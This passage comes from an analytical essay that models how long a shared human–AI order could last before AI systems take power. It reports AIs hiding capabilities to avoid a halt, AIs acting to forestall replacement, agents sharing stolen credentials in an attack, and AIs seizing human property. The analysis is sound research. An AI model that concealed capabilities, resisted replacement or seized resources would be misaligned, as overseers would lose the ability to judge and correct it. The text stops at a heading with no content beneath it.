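*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) applies stochastic stability to AI agents that trade with one another. Each agent grows either hops or barley and needs a partner with the other crop to brew beer. It gives some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in taking over more farms. An agent that gives humans nothing can expand faster, but other agents can see its principles and refuse to trade with it.

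"Norm enforcers" give a share s to humans and trade only with agents that follow the same rule. If s is one half, they drive out selfish agents that make up less than a third of the population. Above a third, selfish agents drive out the enforcers. The threshold is the same as in the game of two standards, with enforcers in the place of the old standard. A few selfish mutants die out, but persistent mutation eventually favours them. When mutations are very rare, a population of ten spends about 0.2% of the long run with enforcers in charge, and larger populations spend even less.

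A population can be formally unstable and still stay aligned for tens of thousands of periods. In Chassang's two-type model, a single selfish newcomer takes over a population of N enforcers with probability 1.5^(−(N−1)), which is 2.6% for ten farms and 0.05% for twenty. If one farm changes hands per period and each farm mutates with probability 0.0001 per period, an aligned population of ten would last about 38,000 periods on average and one of twenty about 1.1 million.

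Chassang also ran simulations in which OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. Alignment declined in every version. Over the whole run, humans received 14% of the beer from agents that shared but traded with anyone, 22% from agents that refused to trade with partners who did not share, and 27% from norm enforcers. In the last twenty rounds, alignment averaged about 6% across these three groups.

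These simulations are weak evidence about the speed of change because they were very noisy. In each round, 40 farms changed hands, and the program had a 25% chance of rewriting one principle at each farm. Chassang chose such high rates to reduce the computation needed. The simulations are better evidence about the direction of change. In the two-type model, mutations towards selfishness and back are equally likely, but Chassang points out that there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it.

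A fourth design, "pragmatic" enforcers, did better. They share and enforce fully only when enough others do, and relax their principles otherwise. In the two-type model, this removes the disadvantage enforcers have when they are in a minority, so they can recover after a large shock. The system then spends at least half of its time in the aligned state over the long run. In the simulation, a version of the rule gave humans 33% of the beer, although alignment still declined over time.

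### Barrier, noise and attempts in a mixed order

In a mixed order, the barrier would be how many institutions must fail together, or how far power must shift, before humans can no longer recover their position. The noise would include wars, financial crashes, disputed elections and flawed updates to widely used AI systems. An attempt would be any occasion on which such a shock could tip the order, and the time between attempts would roughly set C. If attempts became ten times as frequent, the lifetime would fall to a tenth, unless the ratio of barrier to noise also rose, for example from 10 to 12.3, which would offset the change.

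Suppose three safeguards protect the order: courts that can overrule AI systems, human control of the electricity supply, and an independent body that monitors AI. Each fails in 10% of years, and people repair it before the next year. The order ends only if all three fail in the same year. If the failures are independent, the probability of this is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 per year, so the mean lifetime is 1,000 years. If the failures always coincide, the mean lifetime is 10 years. If they are partly correlated, it is closer to 10 years than one might expect.

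| How the three safeguards fail | Mean lifetime |
|---|---|
| Independently, with repairs every year | 1,000 years |
| Mostly independently, but one year in 100 brings a shock that disables all three | 93 years |
| Independently, but nobody repairs them | 18 years |
| Always together | 10 years |

Each safeguard fails in 10% of years in both cases, so their individual failure records would look the same. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would raise the lifetime from 1,000 to 10,000 years in the first case, but only from 93 to 99 years in the second. When safeguards share causes of failure, removing those causes extends the lifetime far more than adding safeguards.

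AI could easily create shared causes of failure. If the courts, the electricity grid and the monitoring body all relied on copies of one model, a single flaw could disable all three. Agents can also spread failures among themselves. Chassang discusses the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In that attack, AI agents used a message board to exchange stolen credentials and attack methods, and some persuaded others to join.

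If independent and coinciding failures seem equally likely, the order has an even chance of ending within 33 years, even though the average of the two lifetimes is about 500 years. Nearly all of that average comes from the much longer lifetime under independent failures. If the order survived those 33 years, the odds would be about 30 to 1 that failures were independent. Survival is strong evidence here because the order is much more likely to end in any given year if failures coincide.

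### Where the analogy with physics is weakest

Nobody knows a function V for a society, and there may not be one. Szabó and Fáth note in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that physical systems usually move on a fixed landscape, while players pursuing their own interests keep changing the landscape for one another. Games with a single potential are the exception. In *Mean First Passage Times and Eyring-Kramers formula for Fluctuating Hydrodynamics*, Liu, Sprittles and Grafke (2024) extended Kramers's formula to systems with conserved quantities and applied it to social segregation. Such results are only as accurate as the equations the modellers chose.

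The lack of an energy function does not rule out this kind of analysis. Berglund describes a theorem by Alexander Wentzell and Mark Freidlin that covers systems without one. The difficulty of the easiest route out, meaning the most likely sequence of pushes that leads to escape, replaces the barrier's height, and the escape time still grows exponentially with this difficulty divided by the noise. But there is no way to measure that difficulty for a society.

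Results for vanishing noise can also be a poor guide to a real population. Miękisz reviews games in which hardly anyone plays the stochastically stable option when noise is low but fixed and the population is large. Even if AI-run societies win in the limit of rare shocks, they might not win at the actual rate of shocks.

Barriers also change, for example when AI systems come to need humans less, and so does the level of noise. If the hazard started at 1% a year and fell by 5% of its value each year, it would add up to about 0.2 over all future years, and the order would have an 82% chance of never ending. The claim that a metastable state must eventually tip therefore assumes that shocks do not die away too quickly.

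Perhaps the most serious problem is the size of the shocks. Kramers's law assumes that very large shocks are so rare that escape takes many small ones. Imkeller and Pavlyukevich (2004), in *First exit times of solutions of non-linear stochastic differential equations*, studied heavy-tailed noise, in which the frequency of shocks larger than a given size falls only as a power of that size. They were motivated by Greenland ice cores, which record abrupt warmings of 5–10 °C within at most a few decades during the last glacial period. An earlier analysis had found heavy-tailed noise in these records.

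With such noise, a system leaves its hollow in a single large jump. For an exit on one side, the mean time is approximately

α × (a/ε)^α,

where a is the distance from the bottom of the hollow to its edge, ε is the scale of the shocks, and α, which lies between 0 and 2, is smaller for heavier tails. At the ice-core value of α = 1.75, doubling a/ε from 10 to 20 raises the mean time from about 98 to 330 time units, a factor of 3.4. In Kramers's law, doubling the ratio of barrier to noise from 10 to 20 multiplies the lifetime by 22,000.

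The formula does not include the height of the barrier, because a large jump clears the slope without climbing it. Institutions that recover quickly from ordinary crises have steep walls, which help greatly against many small shocks but hardly at all against one enormous shock. Exits still occur at a nearly constant hazard, so we could not tell from a steady historical rate of collapse which kind of noise was at work. If wars or AI failures have heavy tails with α = 1.75, a mixed order would have to withstand shocks 14 times as large to last 100 times as long.

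## Lifetimes set by slow drift

An arrangement with no barrier around it can still last a long time if it moves away from its starting point slowly. It may start almost perfectly balanced, linger where an equilibrium used to be, or erode a little with every round of economic growth. These cases differ greatly in how the lifetime is calculated and in which measures would extend it.

### On the knife-edge

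Suppose that humans and AI systems start with equal power, and that whichever side gets ahead can use its lead to get further ahead, for example by influencing laws in its own favour. Equal power is then a knife-edge. Write δ for the initial lead, as a fraction of the lead that would end the mixed order. If the lead grows e-fold (about 2.7 times) every T years, the order lasts for

T × ln(1/δ) years.

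With T = 5 years, the arrangement lasts 23 years if the initial lead is 1% and 46 years if it is 0.01%. Making the initial lead a hundred times smaller therefore only doubles the time, and lasting a century would take an initial lead of about two billionths. Doubling T also doubles the time. Limits on how quickly a lead can compound, such as caps on political spending, may therefore help more than a very careful division of power at the start.

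*Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems* proves a similar formula for slow phases in general. If the speed of a change keeps growing at a rate of at least m, the slow phase ends within (1/m) × ln(S/G), where G is the starting speed and S is the speed at which the phase no longer counts as slow.

Random events limit how exact a balance can be. If elections and new products shift power by about 1% in a typical year, a lead of 0.01% will not stay that small, and the order will probably last closer to 23 years than 46. Koch, Nandan and colleagues simulated a system passing an unstable equilibrium and found that it spent less time there when the noise was stronger (*Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems*, 2024).

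Biologists have seen crawl-bys past an unstable equilibrium in animal populations. *Long transients in ecology* (Morozov, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) describes laboratory populations of flour beetles that stayed almost constant in size for a long time before they began to oscillate. Their starting numbers had apparently put them near a saddle, the mathematical name for the mountain pass described earlier. Other populations with similar starting numbers showed no such pause.

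Morozov and colleagues also discuss a model in which three species displace one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each species dominates for a long time before the next takes over, and without noise these periods grow longer with every cycle. In the model another takeover always comes, though an observer might conclude from the lengthening periods that the system was settling down.

People can maintain an unstable balance by correcting it, as they do when balancing a broom on one hand. The corrections have to be quick compared with T. If a lead doubles within months and legislatures take years to respond, their corrections will usually come too late.

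### The ghost of a vanished equilibrium

When μ is just above zero in the earlier rule dx/dt = μ + x², crossing the ghost of the two vanished equilibria takes about

π/√μ.

The crossing takes 31 time units at μ = 0.01 and 63 at μ = 0.0025, so quartering μ doubles the time. At μ = 0.01, the system spends half of that time between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1. If a time unit is a year, a mixed order could last for decades after conditions had gone slightly past the tipping point, even though it no longer had a stable equilibrium.

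Morozov and colleagues illustrate this with a model of oxygen and plankton in the ocean, built to study the effects of global warming. If plankton produce oxygen too slowly, the model's only stable state has neither plankton nor oxygen. Just past that tipping point, the oxygen level falls quickly, stays within 10% of its ghost value from about time 30 to time 300, and then collapses, even though no outside condition changes at time 300. Morozov and colleagues also link ghosts to real shifts, including lakes that turned from clear to murky and Caribbean reefs where seaweed replaced coral. These transients lasted between five and fifty generations.

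*Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* models people and the ecosystems they depend on. The simulated systems also look stable for a long time after passing the tipping point, then collapse rapidly without any recent shock, so anyone who examined only the events just before the collapse would miss the cause.

Noise shortens the time a system spends in a ghost much less than the time it spends near a knife-edge. Koch and colleagues found that the time in a ghost stayed constant over a hundredfold range of noise and halved only under stronger noise. In a ghost, a push in either direction leaves the system on the same slow slope, whereas a push near a knife-edge starts its departure early.

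A record of past behaviour may not show whether a ghost or a barrier kept a system in place. In simulations from *Noise can create or erase long transient dynamics*, random shocks made populations jump between two stable states, which produced records that looked like long transients.

A system can also pass several ghosts in a row, because the path out of one may lead into the next. Koch and colleagues call such a chain a ghost channel. Koch and Nandan add that in systems with several variables, many different trajectories can come together at a ghost, slow down there and then leave in more than one direction. A mixed order could therefore go through a series of apparently settled phases, and observers might learn little from its behaviour in one phase about what would follow.

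A system can change slowly even when conditions are fixed. Gorban (2020), in *Singularities of transient processes in dynamics and beyond*, recalls that chemists who saw unexpectedly slow reactions on catalysts at first blamed drifting conditions. Mathematicians then showed that the reactions' own dynamics could cause the delay. For the same reason, freezing AI capability would not necessarily preserve a mixed order, because if conditions had already passed the tipping point, power would go on shifting, slowly at first.

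### Dilution of the owners' share

Humans own nearly all capital today, and some people expect them to live off it once AI does most of the work. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that the human share would shrink even if humans started with all the capital, the rule of law held and nobody seized anything. Whenever the economy grows, some of the new wealth goes to newcomers, in this case independent AI systems, and their wealth then compounds too. Millidge compares human owners to the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution.

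If owners lose a fraction l of their share in each round of growth, (1 − l)^n of it is left after n rounds. A loss of 1% per round halves their share in 69 rounds, and a loss of 10% halves it in about 7. Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of the value in today's economy, and that the same was true in the Industrial Revolution. At that rate, their share would at least halve each round.

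These numbers convert to years according to the length of a round. If a round is the time the economy takes to double, it lasts about 30 years at 2.3% annual growth, ten years at 7% and one year at 100%.

| Length of a round | Time to halve the share at a 1% leak | At a 10% leak | At a 50% leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 2,100 years | 200 years | 30 years |
| 10 years | 690 years | 66 years | 10 years |
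| 1 year | 69 years | 7 years | 1 year |

In the table, the leak applies to all of the owners' wealth. A milder reading of a 10% leak is that human wealth grows at 90% of the economy's rate. The human share then halves after ten doublings of the economy, or after a hundred if the leak is 1%.

Millidge gives several reasons to expect a large leak. Most growth during an economic revolution happens in new firms, and even today no fund can buy a stake in every start-up. To keep all the gains, investors would also have to know what each venture was worth to its founders and charge them exactly that much for capital, which is impossible when nobody can predict which ventures will succeed.

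Humans could lose control of the economy while they still own most of it on paper. Managers already know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would have a larger advantage. The years in the table may therefore overstate how long a mixed order would last.

Millidge expects the transition to take many decades or even centuries. This estimate is a judgement about how fast an AI economy could physically expand, not a result of the leak formula. It assumes peace, ordinary economic conditions and gradual growth limited by computing, energy and the time needed to build infrastructure. Without these limits, each round would be shorter. Millidge also warns that AI systems might coordinate against humans who tried to take all of their surplus, which would end the peace the estimate assumes.

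On the other hand, Millidge expects human political power on Earth to outlast human economic power, and politics could stop the dilution. Suppose humans lose 10% of their share in each round, but taxes transfer 5% of the AI systems' share back to them. The human share then falls until it levels off at one-third. In general, it settles at t/(t + l), where l is the fraction of their share that humans lose each round and t is the fraction of the AI systems' share that taxes return. But this equilibrium lasts only as long as someone can make the AI systems pay the taxes.

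### Stability can end before anything visible happens

With a ghost, the system still looks settled after the equilibrium has disappeared. A similar delay can occur when the equilibrium remains but stops attracting nearby states. *Nonequilibrium Transient Centers* analyses an epidemic model in which the population size changes slowly. At first, any outbreak dies out. Later, outbreaks can spread, but by then the number of infected people is so close to zero that the disease takes a long time to come back. Epidemiologists call such a quiet spell a honeymoon period.

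Mathematicians call the effect delayed loss of stability, and a mixed order could show it too. Suppose 1% of firms let AI systems bypass human oversight. As long as AI depends on people, these firms lose business and the practice becomes rarer. Once AI stops depending on people, the practice becomes profitable and spreads. Suppose its growth rate rises steadily from −1 per year, twenty years before this turning point, to +1 per year, twenty years after it. By the turning point, only about one firm in two million still bypasses oversight. The practice takes another twenty years to return to 1%, because only then has its growth made up for the earlier decline.

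The delay is shorter if some firms keep experimenting. If the practice never falls below 0.1% of firms, it returns to 1% about ten years after the turning point instead of twenty. In both cases, the conditions in Mohseni's bargaining model could fail years before anyone noticed a change in who held power.

The early trend can even be the opposite of the eventual outcome. In a model that Morozov and colleagues discuss, two species compete and one grows 500 times as fast as the other. The fast species seems to be dying out over the first twenty time units, yet it ends up as the only survivor. The outcome depends on the slow decline of its rival.

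A delay also leaves time to act. In the rule dx/dt = μ + x², suppose μ has risen to 0.01 and x is moving slowly through the ghost. If μ went back to −1 while x was still below 1, the system would return to its old equilibrium. A smaller correction, to −0.04, would work only while x was below 0.2, so the longer people wait, the larger the correction they need.

### Slow recovery as a warning sign

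A system that is about to lose its equilibrium often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern called critical slowing down. When μ is negative, a small disturbance in the rule above shrinks at a rate of 2√(−μ), so it takes half a time unit to shrink by a factor of e at μ = −1 and five time units at μ = −0.01. New shocks then arrive before the effects of old ones have faded, so fluctuations grow and successive measurements become more alike. With very weak noise, the variance would rise tenfold between these two values of μ, and the correlation between measurements one time unit apart would rise from 0.14 to 0.82. Researchers use increases in variance and correlation as early warning signals.

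Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, looked for these signals in farming societies of the US Southwest between about 500 and 1300 CE. Tree rings in old timbers record how many trees people felled for building each year. Construction boomed and collapsed several times as people changed where they lived, how they built and what pottery they made. In the decades before four of the five transformations, the amount of construction became more alike from one year to the next. Scheffer and colleagues compared the data with 1,000 randomised series and estimated that such a pattern had about a 0.4% probability of arising by chance. These societies had survived other bad harvests, so bad harvests alone do not explain the collapses.

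This evidence is encouraging, but it covers only five cases, and tree felling is an indirect measure of whether people still accepted the existing order. Every period in the study also ended in a transformation, so the results cannot show how often the signals appear in societies that then continue as before. There is little other social evidence. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, which examined two transformations in the same region, noted that social scientists rarely run such tests.

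The signals also do not indicate which way a system will move. In *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), a study of students' mathematics practice, about 78% of the students with early signals later moved to a markedly different level of performance, which could be higher or lower.

Early-warning signals have performed poorly in tests that include systems that did not collapse. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, compared five bee colonies that collapsed after a mite infestation with five that survived. If one colony is taken from each group, guessing would identify the one that collapsed half the time. Rising variance in hive temperature identified it in 32% of pairs with daily averages and 53% with readings every twenty minutes. Rising correlation between successive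 readings did so in 48% and 38%. A fall in average temperature did a little better, at 57% and 66%, although ten hives are too few for firm conclusions.

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, found much the same in plankton records from nine lakes. The best method correctly classified about 59% of monthly records and 71% of yearly ones, and the uncertainty range for both included 50%. One machine-learning model correctly classified 92% of the monthly records that were heading for a critical transition, but only 20% of those that were not. O'Brien and colleagues judged that only four of the 18 plankton groups they examined had gone through the kind of transition the theory describes.

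False alarms and missed warnings both have known causes. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signals but never have a critical transition. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) shows that the signals can stay hidden until very near the tipping point if observers measure the wrong combination of variables. For example, wages and election results might look steady while control over computing is close to tipping.

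Fast change makes detection harder still. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) notes that the usual methods need a long series of measurements taken while conditions drift slowly. In the bee simulations of Proverbio and colleagues, the signals became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days, and a single year of data was never enough. If AI's independence rose from low to high within a few years, annual statistics would give only a handful of data points before the change was over.

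Even perfect measurements would not give warning of every ending. A large shock can tip an order whose barrier has not weakened, and dilution involves no equilibrium that could become unstable. As with the hives, it may be more useful to directly track the quantities that matter, such as the human share of capital and how much AI systems could produce without people.

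## How an expected shift in power can end an arrangement early

Shocks and drift affect an arrangement whether or not anyone foresees them, but an expected shift in power can end one early because people act on what they expect. If humans foresee that AI systems will dominate them in twenty years, they may attack or shut down those systems now, while they can still win. The arrangement would then end twenty years sooner than it would have through drift.

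An AI that expects to become stronger can promise to keep today's terms, but that may not prevent the arrangement from ending early, because nothing will force the AI to keep its promise once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon described it in 1995 as one reason why rational states fight wars that leave both worse off, and Robert Powell developed the argument in 2006. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply it to humans and AI. They cite the First World War and the Peloponnesian War as conflicts arguably caused by fear of a rising rival.

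### Powell's condition

War destroys resources, so there is usually some way to divide them that both sides prefer to fighting. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side therefore expects 40% of the total from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40%.

A shift in power can remove every split that both sides prefer to war. Suppose humans and AI divide a yield of 1 each year. A war would permanently destroy a fraction c of each year's yield and give the winner the rest. Both sides value next year's yield at d times this year's. The AI's chance of winning a war is p(now) this year and p(next) from next year on.

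All present and future yields together are worth 1/(1 − d). If humans fight now, they expect

(1 − p(now)) × (1 − c)/(1 − d).

If they wait, the AI can offer them at most this year's whole yield. From next year it will accept no less than it could win by fighting, which is p(next) × (1 − c)/(1 − d). Waiting is therefore worth at most

[1 − d × p(next) × (1 − c)]/(1 − d)

to humans. They do better by fighting now if

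d × p(next) − p(now) > c/(1 − c).

Suppose c = 0.2 and d = 0.95, so the right-hand side is 0.25. If the AI's chance of winning jumps from 0.3 to 0.6 in a single year, the left-hand side is 0.27 and bargaining fails. If the chance instead rises by 0.1 a year for three years, the left-hand side is 0.08 in the first year and slightly less in the next two. Peace can then last, even though the AI ends up just as strong.

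Humans have less reason to fight at once if the AI's power rises slowly, because the AI has more time to compensate them for waiting. With these numbers, fighting at once is worth 11.2 yearly yields to humans. If the rise takes one year, the AI can hand over its share of the yield only for that year, and waiting is worth at most 10.9. If the rise takes three years, the AI can hand over its share for all three, and waiting is worth up to 11.8.

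| Rise in the AI's chance of winning | Duration of the rise | Most that humans can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 1 year | 10.9 | Humans fight |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 3 years | 11.8 | Peace is possible |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 6 years | 9.4 | Humans fight |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 12 years | 12.2 | Peace is possible |

The third row shows that small steps do not always prevent conflict. A rise of 0.1 a year is safe if it stops at 0.6 but not if everyone expects it to continue to 0.9. At half that speed, even the larger rise can be peaceful.

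The size of the shift needed to end the peace also depends on how much a war would destroy. If a war would destroy only 5% of the yield, the right-hand side is about 0.05, and a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 in one year is enough. If it would destroy half, no shift is large enough. A way to disable AI systems with little destruction would therefore make it more tempting for humans to act early.

The condition assumes that the winner keeps everything for good. If other developers could rebuild a defeated AI within ten years, victory would be worth less, and humans would have less reason to fight for it. The condition also depends on what humans expect, so a mistaken forecast of rapid AI progress could end an arrangement that would otherwise have lasted. AIs may expect to decline too, and an AI whose owner plans to replace it has a similar reason to act while it can.

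### Halting development and hiding capability

Humans may be able to stop the shift in power without a war. In Mohseni's two-period model, they can either halt AI development, which keeps the current terms for both sides, or let it continue and bargain again with a more capable and independent AI. They halt development if they expect the later bargain to be worse for them than the current one.

Suppose the economy yields 100 and humans get 50. Further development would raise the yield to 1,000, but the AI would then leave humans only 30. Humans therefore halt development and keep their 50, although a split of 100 for them and 900 for the AI would have been better for both. If the AI could bind itself to that split in advance, humans would have no reason to halt. An AI that cared enough about humans would not need to bind itself. Mohseni thinks a binding device has the best chance if the parties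 build it while humans still have leverage, because they must bargain over its terms and a later AI might evade enforcement.

A war is likely to end a mixed order, in which humans and AI both have power. Halting the shift in power can prolong such an order by keeping the terms between them the same for as long as the halt holds. But humans need to know when to halt, and the AI may not want them to know.

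Mohseni assumes that humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, but that such AIs are rare enough for humans to continue when tests find nothing unusual. If continuing is worth V to the AI and tests expose concealment with probability η, the AI benefits from hiding its capability whenever what it gives up to do so is worth less than (1 − η)V. With V = 100 and η = 0.6, that threshold is 40.

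Under these assumptions, all highly capable AIs hide their capabilities, whether aligned or not. An aligned AI may also want development to continue, perhaps because of the good it expects to do. Tests then provide no information about capability, and catching an AI hiding its capabilities does not show that it is misaligned. Mohseni therefore advises against making a halt depend on capability alone. The result relies on AIs having little reason not to hide. An AI's strong aversion to deceiving people could outweigh any gain from continued development.

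Concealing a shift in power makes it harder for humans to time a halt. They may suspect concealment and act on weak evidence, or trust the tests and discover the shift only when they can no longer respond.

Goldstein (2026) argues in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* that poor information and commitment problems are both especially likely between humans and AI. Goldstein points out that AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and humans and AIs analyse information differently. Poor information can cause a war even if power is not shifting. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of resources and each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each side then expects to get 56% of the original resources by fighting, and no split can give both sides that much.

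### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Under present law, AI systems are property, and their owners may delete or reprogram them. Salib and Goldstein argue that this puts humans and misaligned AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. So each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

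A treaty against attacking would not help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that humans could credibly promise not to delete AIs. Humans would have to give something up to keep such a promise, and the stronger they expect AIs to become, the more reason they have to break it.

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Companies already have these private-law rights. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce small bargains like this one, and both sides gain from each. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth more than the 5,000 gained from a surprise attack.

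This calculation gives future exchanges full weight. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting them would generally just raise the number of exchanges required, but that holds only if the discount is very small. If each exchange has a probability h of being the last, the expected value of trade is 3/h, which is more than 5,000 only if h is below 0.06%. Above that risk, attacking has the higher expected value, however many more exchanges are possible.

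A known end date would make peace less stable. If everyone knew that trade would stop in 2060, each side would want to attack shortly before then, and before the other did. By the same reasoning, each would want to attack earlier still, until both wanted to attack now. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation in their model requires an open-ended future.

Even open-ended trade requires trust, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack too. When trade is worth only slightly more than 5,000, attacking is still the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to attack or trade. Trade becomes the safer, or risk-dominant, choice once it is worth more than 6,000, which takes 2,000 exchanges. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights could help by signalling that humans intend to trade.

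There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in that conflict expected the other to become useless to it within a few decades.

### When humans have nothing left to sell

Salib and Goldstein agree that their proposal fails if humans no longer have anything AIs want. They expect it to be a long time before that happens, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could complete a tax return in half an hour still gains by paying an accountant $300 to do it, because the lawyer can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI that is short of chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, and use the computing power it saves for something more valuable.

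An AI gains from trading with humans only if human workers do not use up the resource it lacks. An AI short of energy would lose by leaving humans the energy they need to live. A more capable AI could solve that problem, for example by developing fusion power, after which chips would be the limit instead. But the gains from trade still end once AI no longer depends on humans, as in Mohseni's bargaining model. Salib and Goldstein set aside AIs so powerful that they need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them, since no grant of rights would restrain such systems.

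Salib and Goldstein's proposal would deny AIs the right to improve themselves, because a sudden gain in capability could make earlier promises worthless. It would also deny them the right to copy themselves freely and any general right to privacy, since privacy could hide new capabilities. In terms of Powell's condition, these limits would slow the shift in power and make it easier to see. Salib and Goldstein also mention a system that would automatically destroy resources valuable to AIs if AIs seized power. This would raise c, but it would help only if AIs knew about the system and could not disable it.

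In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that AIs with rights would have less reason to deceive and manipulate people. If those rights protected them from shutdown, they would also have less reason to hide their capabilities. But humans would then have given up their ability to halt the shift in power, and could not be sure of keeping today's terms after the AIs became stronger.

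Mohseni also attributes to Barnett the argument that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them, because satisfying people who care only about consumption takes few resources. This argument does not depend on gains from trade, but it gives a reason to expect only that people would stay comfortable, not that they would keep their power.

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that a law all parties accept matters more than machines sharing human values. Under such a law, humans could live on income from what they own, even if nobody needed their work. But someone must still enforce the law once humans cannot.

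### "It could be us next"

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi gives a reason why AIs might enforce such a law themselves. Assadi also wants AIs to have rights to wages and property, but assumes that humans may eventually do no useful work. Assadi argues that AIs would still leave human property alone, because taking it would set a precedent that owners can lose everything once they are no longer useful. An AI that expects newer models to overtake it would not want that precedent.

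Assadi compares this to Alaska, where people and companies own about $1 trillion of property. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take that property. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would then fear for their own property and stop working and investing.

The historical evidence is "war communism", the policy of 1918 to 1921 under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and seized crops from peasants. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, Assadi says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so expropriation cannot explain the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from people whose work the economy needed, which AIs would not be doing if they took it from idle humans.

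Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, similarly argues that AIs could agree to respect the property of anyone who still produces something and take everything from those who don't. Assadi replies that today's productive AIs will one day be unproductive owners themselves, so a rule that allows such seizures threatens them too.

Assadi's argument could therefore still apply after the gains from trade end, but only if AIs believe that their treatment of humans will affect how their successors treat them. Filan doubts this, because humans still eat pigs even though humans may one day be at the mercy of AI. Assadi answers that most people have never considered that possibility, whereas AIs will know from the start that successors are coming. Assadi adds that animals do not respect one another's rights, while humans and AIs could share one system of property.

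### A last generation of AIs

An AI that expects no successor would not fear being robbed next. Filan imagines AIs that nobody can improve on doing 60% of the work, weaker AIs doing the other 40%, and humans doing none. Assadi replies that the strongest AIs would still have to worry about a general strike. If they robbed humans, the weaker AIs might refuse to work for the same wages, or destroy their own hardware to avoid being robbed. Filan objects that the strongest AIs could take over the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi thinks that an economy may always need small, cheap models for simple tasks, so anyone who destroyed them would have to rebuild them.

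Suppose human property is worth 5% of what the strongest AIs own, and a strike would cost them 20% of what they own. Seizing the property pays only if the chance of a strike is below 25%. If human property has shrunk to 1%, through the dilution described earlier, seizing it pays only if the chance is below 5%. So dilution would make human property safer while leaving humans with less power.

The prospect of a last generation of AIs could also end restraint toward humans before that generation arrives. If the AIs just before it expect to lose their property however well they treat humans, they gain nothing by holding back. The same then applies to the AIs before them, and restraint unravels much as trade does when its end date is known. Assadi's argument therefore works best if AIs can never be sure that no successor will come. Assadi suggests this may be so, because changing fashions and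 social habits could make older AIs obsolete even after engineering reaches its limits.

### A leap in coordination

AIs that could coordinate perfectly could agree to seize what humans own and respect one another's property afterwards, so they would not need the precedent of human property to protect their own. Assadi doubts that they could rely on such an agreement, because private information and commitment problems affect even fully rational parties. They might jointly build an AI to enforce the deal, but one of them could hide a back door in it. So the commitment problem that may turn humans against AI may also keep AIs from uniting against humans.

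Filan thinks it unlikely that humans already have every major tool for coordination. Language let humans coordinate in ways other animals could not, and AIs might develop another such tool, for instance by accurately simulating one another. Assadi replies that a large gap in ability need not lead to expropriation if both parties began under the same law. Amazon is vastly better organised than someone selling ice cream on a beach, yet it does not seize the ice cream. But courts and police more powerful than Amazon protect the seller, which weakens the comparison. Assadi also argues that AIs without the new tool would fear being expropriated next, and that humans might be able to upgrade themselves to keep up.

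Assadi concedes that property rights would not restrain a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that quickly outgrew the rest of the economy, because it would not need anyone else's trust or labour. Assadi's personal estimate in the essay is a 5–10% chance of an explosion in AI capability driven by software alone. In the interview, Assadi's personal estimate of the risk of outcomes such as human extinction or enslavement is roughly 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

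A general breakdown could also start with one offender. Filan suggests that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property. With 100 AIs acting independently, there is a 39% chance that at least one does so, and once one does, the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning and suggests that AIs might police one another to protect the system. Assadi also accepts that taking part of a weaker group's property can be economically rational, so the fear of being next may prevent total expropriation but not forced sales.

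AI property rights might delay the shift in power simply by making AIs less profitable to train. If AIs could keep their wages, companies might not recover the cost of training them, and Filan has asked whether the proposal is a disguised pause on AI development. Assadi answers that it would act as a pause only if alignment is hard, since otherwise companies could train AIs to hand over their earnings willingly. A pause would slow the AI's rise and so make peace easier to keep under Powell's condition, even if AIs never came to care about the precedent.

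## How long empires and states have lasted

The models so far give a lifetime in years only if we assume a rate, such as how quickly AI systems stop needing people. The historical record contains the actual lifetimes of hundreds of empires and states. None was a mixed human–AI order, but there are enough of them to test whether political orders become more or less likely to end as they age.

### A risk that ignores age

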